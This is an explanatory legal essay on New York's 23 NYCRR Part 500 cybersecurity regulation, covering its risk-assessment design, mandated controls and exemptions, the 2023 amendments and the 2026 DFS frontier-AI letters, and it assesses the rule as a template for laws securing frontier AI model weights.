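# New York's financial cybersecurity regulation as a model for frontier AI security law

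## What the New York regulation is and how its parts fit together

Part 500 of Title 23 of New York's official rules (23 NYCRR Part 500) is the cybersecurity regulation of the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS, or NYDFS in many document titles). It requires banks, insurers and other firms that need a DFS license to run a security program and use specific safeguards. Each firm must also file a yearly statement on its compliance, signed by its highest-ranking executive and its head of security. The regulation took effect in March 2017, and DFS rewrote much of it in November 2023. It is relevant to AI because lawmakers are now writing security duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and New York has assigned a unit of DFS to implement the state's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act.

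### The department and its powers

The legislature created DFS in 2011, after the 2008 financial crisis, by merging the state's insurance and banking departments. Adrienne Harris, then its superintendent, told legislators at the fiscal 2026 budget hearing that DFS regulated over 3,000 financial institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets.

Part 500 is a regulation, not a statute. The superintendent issued it under general powers in the Financial Services Law, and NYDFS's 2023 *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* adds provisions of the Banking Law and the Insurance Law as authority. The legislature therefore never voted on the list of security controls, and DFS can change it after publishing a proposal and taking comments.

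DFS may demand any document about a firm's security program, and it may inspect the records behind each yearly filing for five years. A single act or omission is enough for a violation, as is a material failure to comply with any section for 24 hours. When setting a penalty, the superintendent must weigh many factors, including the harm to consumers, the firm's good faith, its financial resources, and how far its policies match a recognized framework such as that of NIST, the federal standards institute.

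### Whom Part 500 covers and what it protects

A covered entity is any person operating "under or required to operate under" a license, charter, registration or similar authorization under one of those three laws. The words "required to" extend the definition to firms that should have a license but never applied for one. A firm is covered even if another government agency also supervises it. Because the definition depends only on legal status, it includes both an insurance broker working alone and a global bank, though DFS exempts small firms from some duties and places extra ones on the largest, the "Class A companies".

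The rule requires firms to protect their information systems, which include telephone exchanges and building controls, and "nonpublic information", which falls into three categories. Two protect individuals and cover specific kinds of data: health information, and a person's identity combined with something like a Social Security number, an account number or a biometric record. The third is business information whose exposure or alteration would have "a material adverse impact to the business, operations or security of the covered entity".

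An AI developer's most valuable files would easily fit that last definition. But the definition's main test is harm to the company that holds the information. It protects outsiders only where DFS has listed their data by type, and it does not address harm to the public at large from a theft. An AI law based on this text would need new language to cover that harm.

### From the 2016 proposal to the end of the phase-in

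Superintendent Maria Vullo proposed the rule in 2016. The introduction to NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2016) already listed nation-states first among the threats, ahead of terrorist organizations and independent criminals. The regulation took effect on March 1, 2017, and the first yearly certifications were due in February 2018.

The 2023 overhaul took longer. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations*, DFS circulated a first draft in July 2022, revised it that November and again in June 2023, and issued the final text on November 1, 2023. Its reasons were that attackers had grown more sophisticated, attacks had become easier to carry out, and firms could now buy better defenses at reasonable cost.

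Even then the new duties arrived in stages. Firms had 30 days to adapt to the new rules on reporting and certification, and 180 days for most of the rest. They had a year for governance, encryption and incident planning, and 18 months for vulnerability scans, limits on access and defenses against malicious code. They had two years, until November 1, 2025, for the asset inventory and multi-factor authentication, which means a second proof of identity besides a password. DFS allowed the extra time for authentication because of its cost, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Final Cybersecurity Rules* (2025). The filings due in April 2026 were the first to cover these last two provisions, but only for the last two months of 2025. The first filings to cover a full year under the complete rule are due in April 2027.

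The amendment's last provisions became binding three years and four months after its first draft. That delay is probably tolerable for bank security, but it spans several generations of AI models.

Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks*, a client note on two DFS letters of May 2026, mentions in passing that the scope of Part 500 "changed when regulatory amendments recently went into effect". The note gives no details, but it is probably referring to the 2023 amendment, which narrowed several exemptions and had finished phasing in six months earlier. The definition of a covered entity has not changed since 2023, and WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026), from November, still quotes the 2023 wording exactly.

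The number of covered entities may grow slightly. In July 2026 DFS proposed a licensing rule for "buy now, pay later" lenders (Orrick, 2026, *NYDFS proposes rule to implement state BNPL licensing and consumer protection framework*). Newly licensed lenders would presumably come under Part 500. However, the underlying statute has no effect until DFS adopts the rule, and the comment period ran to mid-September (Quinn, 2026, *New York Advances Buy-Now-Pay Later Regulation With Some Significant Changes*).

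The volume of guidance did change. WilmerHale counted seven cybersecurity letters from DFS between January and September 2026. NYDFS's *Measures Regulated Entities Should Consider in a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat Environment* (2026), one of the two May letters, disclaims any new legal requirement, as does the September letter on risk assessments. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that non-binding DFS guidance tends to become the benchmark in later examinations and enforcement. DFS also followed the November 2025 authentication deadline with answers to frequently asked questions, which Ropes & Gray's *NYDFS Regulated Entities Face Stronger Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) called "highly prescriptive". The department's expectations can therefore change within months, even though the binding text changes slowly.

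### Four ways to write a security duty

Suppose a thief has bought an employee's password and is about to try it on the company's login page. The law can deal with that login in four ways.

A fixed mandate requires a specific safeguard, such as multi-factor authentication for everyone who logs in. An inspector can check this quickly, and the requirement applies even if the company thinks its systems hold nothing worth stealing. But safeguards become outdated. The 2017 version of Part 500 gave a text message to a mobile phone as an example of a second factor, and DFS removed that example in 2023.

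A performance standard sets the required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, the standard might require that a stolen password alone not let anyone in, and the company could meet it by handing out hardware tokens or abolishing passwords. But somebody has to measure the result, and security is hard to measure because a system that no one has broken into may be strong or may never have been attacked.

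Under management-based regulation, the company has to work out how an intruder might get in, choose controls to match, write down its reasons and revisit them. The regulator reviews the quality of that work. This approach uses the company's knowledge of its own systems, which is far better than the regulator's. It also leaves the judgment to the company, which pays for the controls and so has some reason to conclude that it needs few of them.

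A disclosure duty requires a company to publish, or report to an authority, how its employees log in. A company that relies on passwords alone complies if it says so. The law sets no minimum standard, and a regulator can punish only a failure to disclose or a false statement. Any improvement has to come from readers who understand the disclosure and can act on it.

Part 500's access rule has changed from mainly management-based to a fixed mandate. The 2017 text read, "Based on its risk assessment, each covered entity shall use effective controls", and gave multi-factor authentication as one option. Multi-factor authentication was mandatory only for people connecting from an external network, and even then the chief information security officer (CISO), who runs the security program, could approve an equivalent. Since November 2025, the general rule has required it for any individual accessing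 any of the firm's information systems, though the CISO may still approve a substitute in writing if it is "reasonably equivalent or more secure".

### Why lawyers can call it a hybrid

The table sorts the main sections of the amended NYDFS text by the same four types. Some placements are judgment calls, because several sections mix two types in one sentence.

| Section | Main duty | Type |
|---|---|---|
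| 500.2 and 500.9 | Run a security program that rests on a risk assessment; update the assessment at least yearly | Management-based |
| 500.3 | Adopt written policies on fifteen listed subjects, so far as they apply | Management-based |
| 500.4 | Appoint a CISO; have the board oversee cyber risk | Management-based, with one fixed post |
| 500.5 | Look for weaknesses and repair them | Mixed: a yearly test break-in is fixed, the frequency of scans follows the risk assessment |
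| 500.7 | Limit each user's access to what the job needs | Mixed: named steps and a yearly review, on the basis of the risk assessment |
| 500.11 | Set security policies for outside service providers | Management-based |
| 500.12 | Use multi-factor authentication | Fixed mandate, with substitutes the CISO approves |
| 500.13 | Keep an inventory of information systems | Mixed: the inventory is fixed, the firm decides how often to update it |
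| 500.14 | Monitor users, block malicious code, train staff | Mixed: yearly training is fixed, most monitoring is risk-based |
| 500.15 | Encrypt nonpublic information | Fixed mandate, with substitutes for stored data only |
| 500.16 | Plan for incidents and recovery | Management-based, with fixed yearly tests |
| 500.17 | Report incidents within 72 hours and extortion payments within 24; file the yearly statement | Disclosure, to DFS and not to the public |

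No row in the table is a pure performance standard, but some requirements contain performance language. Encryption must meet "industry standards", and a substitute for a named control must be about as secure as the control it replaces. The penalty section treats a failure to prevent unauthorized access as a violation only if it is "due to noncompliance with any section", so a firm that did everything in the table and still lost data has not broken the rule merely by losing it.

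The regulation's parts depend on one another. A firm assesses its risks and designs its program around the results. The assessment is the weak point because, as Mondaq's *NYDFS Sets Important Expectations For Part 500 Risk Assessments* points out, the regulation doesn't describe what an adequate one looks like. A careless or self-serving assessment could justify a thin program. The named controls limit the damage, since encryption and multi-factor authentication stay on the list whatever the firm concludes about its risks. In the yearly filing, two people then sign their names to the claim that the firm did all this, and DFS can ask for the evidence.

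### Model weights and the companies that hold them

A large AI model is a set of files containing numbers called weights. Training starts with random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialized chips, until the model performs well. The weights can be enormously expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of the day, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The RAISE Act defines a large frontier developer by its training computation (more than 10^26 operations) and its group revenue (more than $500 million in the preceding year).

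Theft matters because many of a developer's safeguards do not protect a stolen copy of the model. The developer can watch for misuse and close accounts, but a thief can run the model with nobody watching and retrain it until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. DFS described one of the dangers in the second of its May 2026 letters, which Greenberg Traurig quotes. The letter defines frontier models as those that "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding and exploiting software flaws. A developer also cannot recall a stolen copy the way a bank can cancel a stolen credit card. Much of the harm would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, so the company has less reason to spend on preventing it than the public would want.

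Whether New York's combination would suit these companies better than a list of fixed mandates or a duty to disclose what they do depends largely on whether anyone yet knows which controls keep model weights safe from a capable government. If those controls are well established, the law can require them and skip the risk assessment. If they aren't, a fixed list may lock in the wrong defenses, and leaving developers some judgment looks more attractive. But that judgment is worth little unless the regulator has staff who can tell a serious assessment from a convenient one. Disclosure is the least burdensome of the three for both developers and the regulator, but the public version would have to omit some details of how a company guards its weights because they would help a thief.

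## Basing the security program on a risk assessment

Part 500 leaves room for a company's own judgment mainly through the risk assessment, a written review of what could go wrong with the company's information systems and how much it would matter. The company bases its security program, its policies and its requirements for suppliers on that assessment. DFS prescribes the procedure and leaves most of the conclusions to the company. Very small firms are exempt from many other duties, including encryption, but they must still assess their risks, because none of the partial exemptions in the amended regulation covers the risk assessment requirement in section 500.9.

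### From the assessment to the supplier contract

Section 500.9 requires a company to assess its risks under written procedures and to document the result. The procedures must include criteria for sorting threats and for judging whether existing controls are adequate. They must also describe how the company will mitigate or accept the risks it finds. The company has to consider its business, the nonpublic information it holds, the systems it uses and the controls available to it. But it writes the criteria itself, so it decides which risks count as high or low and which to accept.

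The 2017 rule defined "risk assessment" only by reference to section 500.9. The 2023 amendment replaced this with a fuller definition that covers risks to customers, "other organizations and critical infrastructure" as well as to the company. This goes further than the definition of nonpublic information, whose business category depends only on harm to the company. An AI developer using the newer definition would have to consider how a thief could harm other people with stolen weights. A reluctant developer could still argue that the definition excludes this harm, because it covers only risks "resulting from the operation of an information system", and a thief would run the stolen model on other computers.

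Section 500.2 requires a company's security program to perform six functions: identify risks, defend the company's systems and the information on them, detect attacks, respond to them, restore normal operations, and make the reports that regulators require. But it doesn't specify products, staffing levels or response times, so two companies with different risk assessments can run very different programs and both comply.

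Section 500.3 lists fifteen subjects for the written policies to cover, from access controls and physical security to the retirement of old equipment. The company decides what the policies say and may skip a subject that doesn't apply to its operations. A senior officer or the board must approve the policies at least once a year.

Section 500.11 also requires a company to have written policies, based on the assessment, for outside suppliers that can access nonpublic information. The company must identify these suppliers, rate the risk each presents, set minimum security practices for them, check them before relying on them, and reassess them periodically. Where relevant, its policies must include guidelines on suppliers' use of authentication and encryption, notice of incidents, and promises about their security. DFS prescribes no contract terms. The guidelines may concern "due diligence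 and/or contractual protections", so a company with little bargaining power can investigate a supplier instead of obtaining promises from it.

Part 500 imposes duties on suppliers only through their agreements with covered entities, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* points out. That would be a serious gap for an AI developer whose weights are stored in another company's data center, since their security would depend partly on the terms the developer could negotiate.

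### How the 2016 proposal became a risk-based rule

The proposal that NYDFS published in September 2016 gave firms much less discretion. It would have required a yearly penetration test (an authorized attempt to break in), a quarterly vulnerability check, and a yearly assessment of every supplier with access to the firm's systems or nonpublic information. Firms would have had to encrypt all nonpublic information. Where encryption was infeasible, they could have used a substitute, but only for the first year for data in transit and the first five years for stored data. The proposal would also have required a yearly risk assessment, but most of the controls would have applied regardless of the results.

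DFS received more than 150 comments on its proposal. Proskauer's *Financial Industry Groups Criticize New York Department of Financial Services Cybersecurity Proposal* (2016) summarizes a joint letter that eight trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the securities industry's SIFMA, sent in November. The groups objected to "one-size-fits-all" duties and asked to direct their money to the systems most at risk. They also claimed that some mandates would weaken security. Encrypting nearly everything, they said, would require firms to distribute keys to many applications, giving thieves more places to find one, and it could stop monitoring tools from inspecting data for signs of an intruder. Requiring multi-factor authentication on virtually every system would encourage workarounds. The groups had an interest in a cheaper rule, but their point about keys is a fair technical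 objection.

DFS gave way on much of this in a revised proposal of December 28, 2016. *NYDFS’ Revision of Proposed Cybersecurity Regulation for Financial Services Companies* (Vitale, Yaeger and Gillespie, 2017) lists the duties that DFS newly tied to the risk assessment: penetration testing, audit trails, limits on user access, supplier policies, multi-factor authentication and encryption. The revised proposal also required a "periodic" assessment instead of a yearly one, and suppliers no longer had to warrant that their products contained no "viruses, trap doors, time bombs".

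The final rule followed on February 16, 2017, with few substantive changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Cybersecurity Regulations* (2017). One change, shown in NYDFS's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500 and Final 23 NYCRR* (2017), cut the retention period to three years for logs that help a firm detect attacks. The December revision had required firms to keep audit trails for five years, down from six in the September draft.

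DFS said the risk-based wording clarified what it had always intended, but the change looks more like a concession. Although DFS had promised in the introduction to its September proposal not to be "overly prescriptive", the proposal told every firm to encrypt everything.

NYDFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR* records that the department did refuse two requests. Some commenters wanted guidance instead of a regulation, and some wanted permission to substitute their own risk-based controls for the required ones. The department added that the risk assessment "is not intended to permit a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses".

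### What changed in 2023

Under the 2017 text, a firm had to update its assessment "as reasonably necessary" to address changes in its systems, information or business. A firm that saw no such changes could leave an old assessment in place for years. The amended section requires an update at least once a year, the frequency in the 2016 proposal. It also requires one "whenever a change in the business or technology causes a material change" to the firm's cyber risk.

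The second trigger looks broader than the 2017 version, which referred only to changes inside the firm. The new wording doesn't specify whose technology has to change. A new hacking tool could arguably require a bank to update its risk assessment even if the bank has changed nothing, although the bank first judges whether its risk has changed materially.

An early NYDFS draft of the amendment would have required firms to consider their size, staffing and governance when assessing risk, but the agency left that requirement out of the final definition. A short-staffed firm might have cited that sentence in its favor. Such a firm can still cite the requirement to consider the particular risks of its business.

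The amendment expanded the risk assessment's role in one requirement, how often firms must check for vulnerabilities. The 2016 proposal had required checks every quarter, and the 2017 rule required them twice a year unless the firm had effective continuous monitoring. Since the amendment, firms must run automated scans "at a frequency determined by the risk assessment". The same amendment removed the risk-based wording from the authentication and encryption requirements.

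### What a low rating changes

Suppose an insurer keeps an archive of old claims that includes names and Social Security numbers. Two employees open it a few times a month. The insurer rates the archive as low risk because hardly anyone would notice if it went offline for a week.

That rating relaxes several duties. The insurer can scan the archive for vulnerabilities less often, but must still scan promptly after any material change to the system. It can repair flaws in riskier systems first, as long as the archive's repairs remain "timely". It can monitor the archive's users more lightly. If an outside company hosts the archive, the insurer can consider the rating when deciding how often to reassess that company. It may not need a detailed audit trail either, because section 500.6 requires one only for events likely to do material harm to normal operations.

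Other duties still apply. The two employees must log in with multi-factor authentication, and the insurer must encrypt the Social Security numbers, unless its CISO approves a substitute on the terms the rule allows. The insurer must list the archive in its asset inventory, review who has access at least once a year, and remove access for anyone who no longer needs it. The yearly penetration test is also compulsory, though the rating could influence how much attention the testers give to this system. The insurer must revisit the whole assessment, including the rating, within a year.

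In this case the fixed duties matter because the rating is wrong. The insurer thought about an outage, but a thief would want the Social Security numbers. Section 500.9 requires criteria for confidentiality as well as availability, so an examiner could fault the assessment. Until then, encryption and the second login factor partly make up for the insurer's mistake, but an intruder who gets past them could go unnoticed for longer because the insurer watches the archive less closely. The insurer should probably also ask why it still has the data, because section 500.13 requires a policy for disposing of personal information that the business no longer needs.

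### Assessments that fit the budget

The insurer made an honest mistake, but a company can reach the same result on purpose without writing anything false. It can choose criteria that give most weight to its own losses, or assign a low probability to an attack it has never experienced. Every "low" rating saves the company money, and the temptation to do this would be stronger for a frontier AI developer. Defenses against a foreign intelligence service are expensive, and almost any estimate of the chance that one will steal a model is defensible because there is little public experience to base it on.

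The named controls, the signed yearly filing and DFS's power to demand documents all limit this danger. Since the 2023 amendment, the board has had to confirm that management "has allocated sufficient resources" to run an effective program, so directors share responsibility for the budget. DFS can also penalize a company for an inadequate assessment.

The largest firms, called Class A companies, must also arrange independent audits of their programs. This check is limited because internal auditors qualify if they are free to reach their own conclusions, and the company designs the audits "based on its risk assessment". If the assessment overlooks a system, the audits could miss it too.

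The bigger weakness concerns accepted risks. DFS warned against cost-benefit analysis in its response to comments, not in the regulation. The regulation lets a company accept a risk, and it is hard to see how a company could decide to do that without comparing the likely loss with the cost of preventing it. The September 2016 proposal would have required firms to record their reasons, "justifying such decisions in light of the risk assessment findings", and to assign accountability for each identified risk. DFS dropped both requirements in its December revision, and the 2023 amendment did not restore them. Complying with them would cost a company very little, and an examiner could test the recorded reasons and question the person accountable. An AI security rule should probably include both.

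### The May 2026 letters on frontier AI

Some commenters on the 2023 amendment raised AI, but DFS declined to add a separate section on it. According to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026), DFS answered that it expected firms to cover AI risks in their assessments and programs. On October 16, 2024, DFS issued guidance titled *Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence and Strategies to Combat Related Risks*. It sent two letters on May 21, 2026.

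DFS addressed one of the two letters to the CISOs of regulated firms. It warned that AI models with a new ability to find and exploit software flaws "may become more available soon", and it urged firms to update their risk assessments now. DFS named no model, but Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026), in *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*, think it was probably responding to Anthropic's Mythos, which had reportedly found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The companion letter lists twenty measures for any "heightened threat environment", such as one caused by war or new technology. Both letters are about protecting financial firms from attackers who use AI, not about protecting the models from theft.

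Neither letter creates a legal duty, but most of the advice elaborates on existing duties. The table draws on Sidley's comparison with Part 500 and on the list of measures in Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters on Responding to a Heightened Cybersecurity Threat* (2026).

| Subject | Binding under Part 500 | Advice in the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Update it yearly and after a material change in cyber risk (500.9) | Cover frontier AI models in the update |
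| Software flaws | Repair them in a "timely" way, the riskiest first (500.5) | Consider faster detection and repair |
| Writing software | Have written procedures for secure development (500.8) | Have people check AI-generated code before use |
| Suppliers | Have risk-based policies (500.11) | Map dependencies and coordinate repairs with critical suppliers |
| Logging in | Use multi-factor authentication (500.12) | Use forms that resist phishing, such as hardware tokens |
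| Incident plans | Test them yearly (500.16) | Consider testing them more often |

The advice can still carry legal weight, because some of the regulation's binding terms are open-ended. A repair schedule that was "timely" in 2024 may be too slow once attackers can exploit new flaws much faster. If frontier models materially change a bank's cyber risk, section 500.9 requires the bank to update its risk assessment, and section 500.2 requires it to base its security program on the updated version. The letter didn't create either duty, but it makes it harder for a bank to claim that it didn't know about the risk. Sidley also notes that DFS has cited earlier industry letters in consent orders, the settlements that end its enforcement cases.

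It isn't always clear which DFS measures are binding. DFS wrote that its measures exceed the minimum controls "in some instances" but, as Greenberg Traurig points out, did not identify those instances, so each firm has to work out which they are. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a firm's latest assessment covers AI-driven attacks and whether it led to any fixes. A firm may turn down a recommendation, but Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026) advises it to write down why, since a refusal without recorded reasons is much harder to defend.

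DFS could issue the letters without the years of drafting and phase-in that the 2023 amendment needed. This is the best argument for making so many requirements depend on the risk assessment, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI. The drawback is that the letters did not raise the legal minimum. A bank can read them, update its assessment, conclude that its present controls are good enough and change nothing. DFS would then have to show that the assessment was inadequate or that the bank had breached some other section. Firms have until April 2027 to submit the first yearly filings that cover the months after the letters, so it is too early to know how many have changed their controls.

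## Choosing which controls to require and which exceptions to allow

Part 500 names certain controls that a bank must use even if its risk assessment finds no significant risks. DFS described them as "minimum cybersecurity best practices" that firms should adopt "regardless of their risk assessment" (quoted in Levine, *Reading the Fine Print*). The 2017 list was short, and firms could avoid much of it. The 2023 amendment added controls and removed some of the exceptions, although DFS dropped several of its stricter ideas while drafting it.

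### Logins and administrators' accounts

For logins from inside a firm's network, the 2017 rule accepted "risk-based authentication" as an alternative to multi-factor authentication. Under that method, software requires further proof of identity only when it detects unusual behavior. The final 2023 text from NYDFS deletes that term and requires multi-factor authentication for everyone. Greenberg Traurig quotes NYDFS's explanation that "all access should be secured, not just access by personnel". According to JD Supra's *New York Raises the Bar Again*, the multi-factor requirement covers customers who log in to an account portal, but not visitors to the public website.

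The two factors must come from different categories: something the user knows, something the user has, or a physical characteristic such as a fingerprint. A password plus a PIN doesn't qualify because the user knows both. Text messages are a weak second factor because criminals can intercept the codes, for instance by persuading a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone. DFS stopped listing text messages as an example of a factor in 2023.

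DFS did not ban texted codes, however. Its July 2025 guidance, which the National Law Review quotes, compared them with apps and tokens and asked firms to weigh the "trade-offs". Five months later DFS published a stricter FAQ answer. Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026) explains that a device now counts as an authentication factor only if it provides cryptographic proof that the user possesses it. A texted code does not seem to provide that proof, so a firm that still relies on one is taking a legal risk as well as a technical one.

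Privileged accounts can do things ordinary accounts cannot, such as create other accounts or change a system's configuration, so an intruder who takes one over may be able to switch off the defenses. The 2017 version of section 500.7 only required firms to limit access to systems with nonpublic information and to review that access periodically. Firms must now limit the number of privileged accounts, give each one only the access the job needs, and use them only for tasks that require them. They must also disable or secure remote-control connections, promptly end departing staff's access, and review everyone's access at least once a year.

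Commenters asked for a safe harbor from these duties, and DFS refused. It described access reviews as "a basic cyber hygiene measure" for businesses of all sizes, as quoted in *NYDFS Proposes Revisions to Second Set of Amendments to the Cybersecurity Regulation* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2023).

Class A companies must also monitor what privileged users do, block commonly used passwords, and run a "privileged access management solution". This is usually software that stores administrators' credentials, releases them for a particular task, and records how people use them.

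### Encryption

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. Section 500.15 requires it for nonpublic information that is stored or sent over external networks. The section does not cover data moving between servers on a firm's internal network, which would be a large omission in a rule for AI developers.

Under the 2017 text, encryption was one of the controls a firm chose based on its risk assessment. If the firm found it infeasible to encrypt stored data or data in transit, its CISO could approve an alternative control. The amendment removed the link to the risk assessment and requires a written policy of encryption "that meets industry standards". It also ended the exception for data in transit, as WilmerHale notes, but kept the one for stored data.

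The difference makes technical sense because encrypting internet traffic is now routine, while an old database may not work properly with encrypted records. Firms could still use the transit exception until November 1, 2024.

### Tests, inventories, monitoring and backups

Section 500.5 pairs the penetration test with vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws. The 2017 version let a firm with effective continuous monitoring skip both, but the current version does not. Most firms now need a yearly penetration test from both outside and inside their networks, because an intruder with a stolen login may start on the inside. They must also run the scans and manually review any systems that the scans miss. Firms set the frequency of the scans based on their own risk assessments, so the strictness of this requirement depends on their judgment.

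An asset inventory lists the systems a firm has to protect. The 2017 regulation included it only as a topic for written policies. Section 500.13 now requires procedures designed to produce a "complete, accurate and documented" inventory, with each system's owner, location, sensitivity, end-of-support date and target recovery time where these apply. Some commenters called this too burdensome. DFS answered that firms need an inventory to identify what to protect and, as Alvarez and colleagues report, pointed smaller companies to a free template on its website. It also told firms to list every asset in the risk assessment, including those that hold no nonpublic information.

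Section 500.14 gained two controls for Class A companies. The first, endpoint detection and response, is software that monitors laptops, servers and other devices for signs of an intruder, such as movement from one machine to the next. The second, central logging, collects records and alerts in one place so that an analyst can connect a strange login on one system with a large download from another.

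The 2017 version of section 500.16 required firms to have an incident response plan but not to keep backups. Firms must now keep the backups they need to restore material operations, protect them from unauthorized changes or destruction, and test at least once a year whether they can restore critical systems from them. These rules are mainly a defense against ransomware, since a firm is under much more pressure to pay if criminals can destroy its backups.

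### Where the CISO may approve a substitute

Part 500 calls a substitute a "compensating control". The table follows the final NYDFS text.

| Control | Who must use it | Is a substitute allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | All firms, with a narrower duty for small ones | Yes, if "reasonably equivalent or more secure"; written approval and yearly review |
| Encryption in transit over external networks | All but small firms | No |
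| Encryption at rest | All but small firms | Yes, if encryption is infeasible and the alternative is "effective"; written approval and yearly review |
| Limits on privileged accounts, yearly access review | All firms | No, though the section rests on the risk assessment |
| Privileged access management and monitoring | Class A | No |
| Blocking common passwords | Class A | Yes, if blocking is infeasible and the substitute is "reasonably equivalent or more secure"; yearly written approval |
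| Penetration tests and scans | All but small firms | No |
| Asset inventory | All firms | No |
| Endpoint detection, central logging | Class A | Yes, if "reasonably equivalent or more secure"; written approval, no set review |
| Protected backups and restoration tests | All but small firms | No |

The test for a substitute differs by control. A firm may replace multi-factor authentication with something about as good, without showing that multi-factor authentication is infeasible. For stored data, the firm must first determine that encryption is infeasible, but the alternative need only be "effective", which is a lower standard than equivalence. Oddly, the rule requires both infeasibility and equivalence only for password blocking, probably the least important of the three controls.

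The CISO decides whether to allow each exception, and DFS doesn't have to approve it in advance. This is quick, and the CISO knows the systems, but the CISO also works for the company that would have to pay for the original control. The CISO's written approval at least gives an examiner something to challenge, and the CISO must also sign the firm's yearly filing.

A firm without a CISO cannot replace multi-factor authentication with another control. This affects small firms, which the rule exempts from appointing a CISO. According to Greenberg Traurig, DFS reasoned that firms with "relatively common information systems" should be able to turn on multi-factor authentication everywhere, and that those with complicated systems "would benefit from having a CISO".

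Suppose an insurer still runs a 1990s claims system that accepts only a password. The simplest solution is probably to put it behind a single sign-on service, which lets employees log in once to reach many applications. DFS accepts this if the service requires multi-factor authentication and nobody can bypass it by logging in to the old system directly. If that won't work, the CISO might approve a combination of measures that lets only a few identified computers connect, records every session, and blocks bulk downloads. DFS's revised answers allow such a combination to include device identifiers that fall short of true authentication.

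DFS gave more advice on substitutes at a training session on February 26, 2026 (Data Protection Report, *NY DFS's New MFA Guidance*, 2026). Paul Hastings' *NYDFS Offers Suggestions on Multifactor Authentication Implementation* reports that substitutes must address the same risks as multi-factor authentication (MFA) and be tailored to specific systems. A CISO who cites the company's firewall as a substitute for MFA on every old application is therefore unlikely to satisfy an examiner.

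### Working out which size tier applies

Part 500 has a full set of duties for most firms, extra duties for Class A companies, and a limited exemption for small ones.

A Class A company has at least $20 million in gross revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, counting all of its own revenue and its affiliates' New York revenue. It also has either more than 2,000 employees on average over those two years or more than $1 billion in worldwide revenue in each of them. Affiliates count toward these totals only if they share information systems, cybersecurity resources or any part of a security program with the company.

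For example, a licensed insurance brokerage might have $60 million in yearly revenue and 150 employees, with a parent company that employs another 5,000 people. The brokerage passes the $20 million test on its own revenue. If it uses the parent's email system or security team, its headcount includes the parent's employees, and the total of 5,150 makes it a Class A company. If the two share nothing, only the brokerage's own revenue and employees count. Those are far below both of the higher thresholds, so it is not Class A.

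The brokerage could therefore avoid the Class A duties by separating its systems from its parent's. Separation might keep an intruder in one company from reaching the other, but the brokerage could also lose the help of a much larger security team. The rule does not define "cybersecurity resources", so it isn't clear how little sharing is enough to trigger the duties.

The small-firm exemption has three alternative tests, and a firm needs to pass only one:

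- fewer than 20 employees and independent contractors, including those of all affiliates;
- less than $7.5 million in gross revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, counting all of the firm's revenue and its affiliates' New York revenue;
- less than $15 million in year-end assets, including those of all affiliates.

The brokerage fails the first two. It almost certainly fails the third, because a parent with 5,000 employees will have more than $15 million in assets. Separating the systems doesn't change this, since only the Class A test ignores affiliates with separate systems. With separate systems, the brokerage is an ordinary covered entity with the full set of duties.

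Under the assets test, the same brokerage would be exempt if it had no parent and held $14 million in assets, despite its 150 employees and $60 million in revenue. A 12-person agency with $3 million in revenue that belongs to the large parent could also be exempt. The parent's staff and assets put the agency over those two limits, but it still qualifies on revenue if the parent earns nothing in New York. If the parent earned $6 million there each year, the total would be $9 million and the agency would lose the exemption. Again, it doesn't matter whether the two companies share systems.

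An exempt firm needs no CISO, penetration test, encryption policy or backup plan. It must still limit access, keep an inventory and train its staff. Since the amendment, it has also needed multi-factor authentication for remote access to its own systems and to outside applications that hold nonpublic information, and for nearly all privileged accounts. The 2017 version exempted small firms from the authentication section.

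DFS raised all three exemption thresholds in 2023, from 10 employees, $5 million in revenue and $10 million in assets. But it also began counting revenue from outside New York, so a firm earning $4 million in New York and $30 million elsewhere met the 2017 revenue test and no longer qualifies under the new one. Hobson (2022), in *Potential Amendments to 23 NYCRR 500*, had asked on behalf of insurance agents for a higher revenue limit, for example $10 million of New York income, but DFS chose a smaller increase.

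Headcount and assets would be poor measures of the harm that a theft from an AI developer could do. A company with a dozen employees and rented chips could hold model weights worth stealing.

### What DFS softened during the drafting

The department published three drafts before the final text. NYDFS's *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* was an informal draft from July 2022. The formal proposal, NYDFS's *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022), followed that November, and NYDFS's *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* in June 2023. In the table, the scans and penetration test apply to all but small firms, and the other duties apply only to Class A companies.

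| Duty | July 2022 | November 2022 | June 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scans | At least weekly for Class A, "regular" for other firms | Frequency follows the risk assessment | Same as November | Same as November |
| Risk assessment by outside experts | Every three years | Every three years | Dropped | Dropped |
| Independent audit | Yearly, internal or external auditors | Yearly, external auditors only | Yearly, internal or external auditors | Based on the risk assessment, internal or external auditors |
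| Who may run the penetration test | A qualified independent party | A qualified internal or external independent party | A qualified internal or external party | Same as June |
| Tool for privileged accounts | A password vault, or a substitute | Privileged access management, no substitute | Same as November | Same as November |

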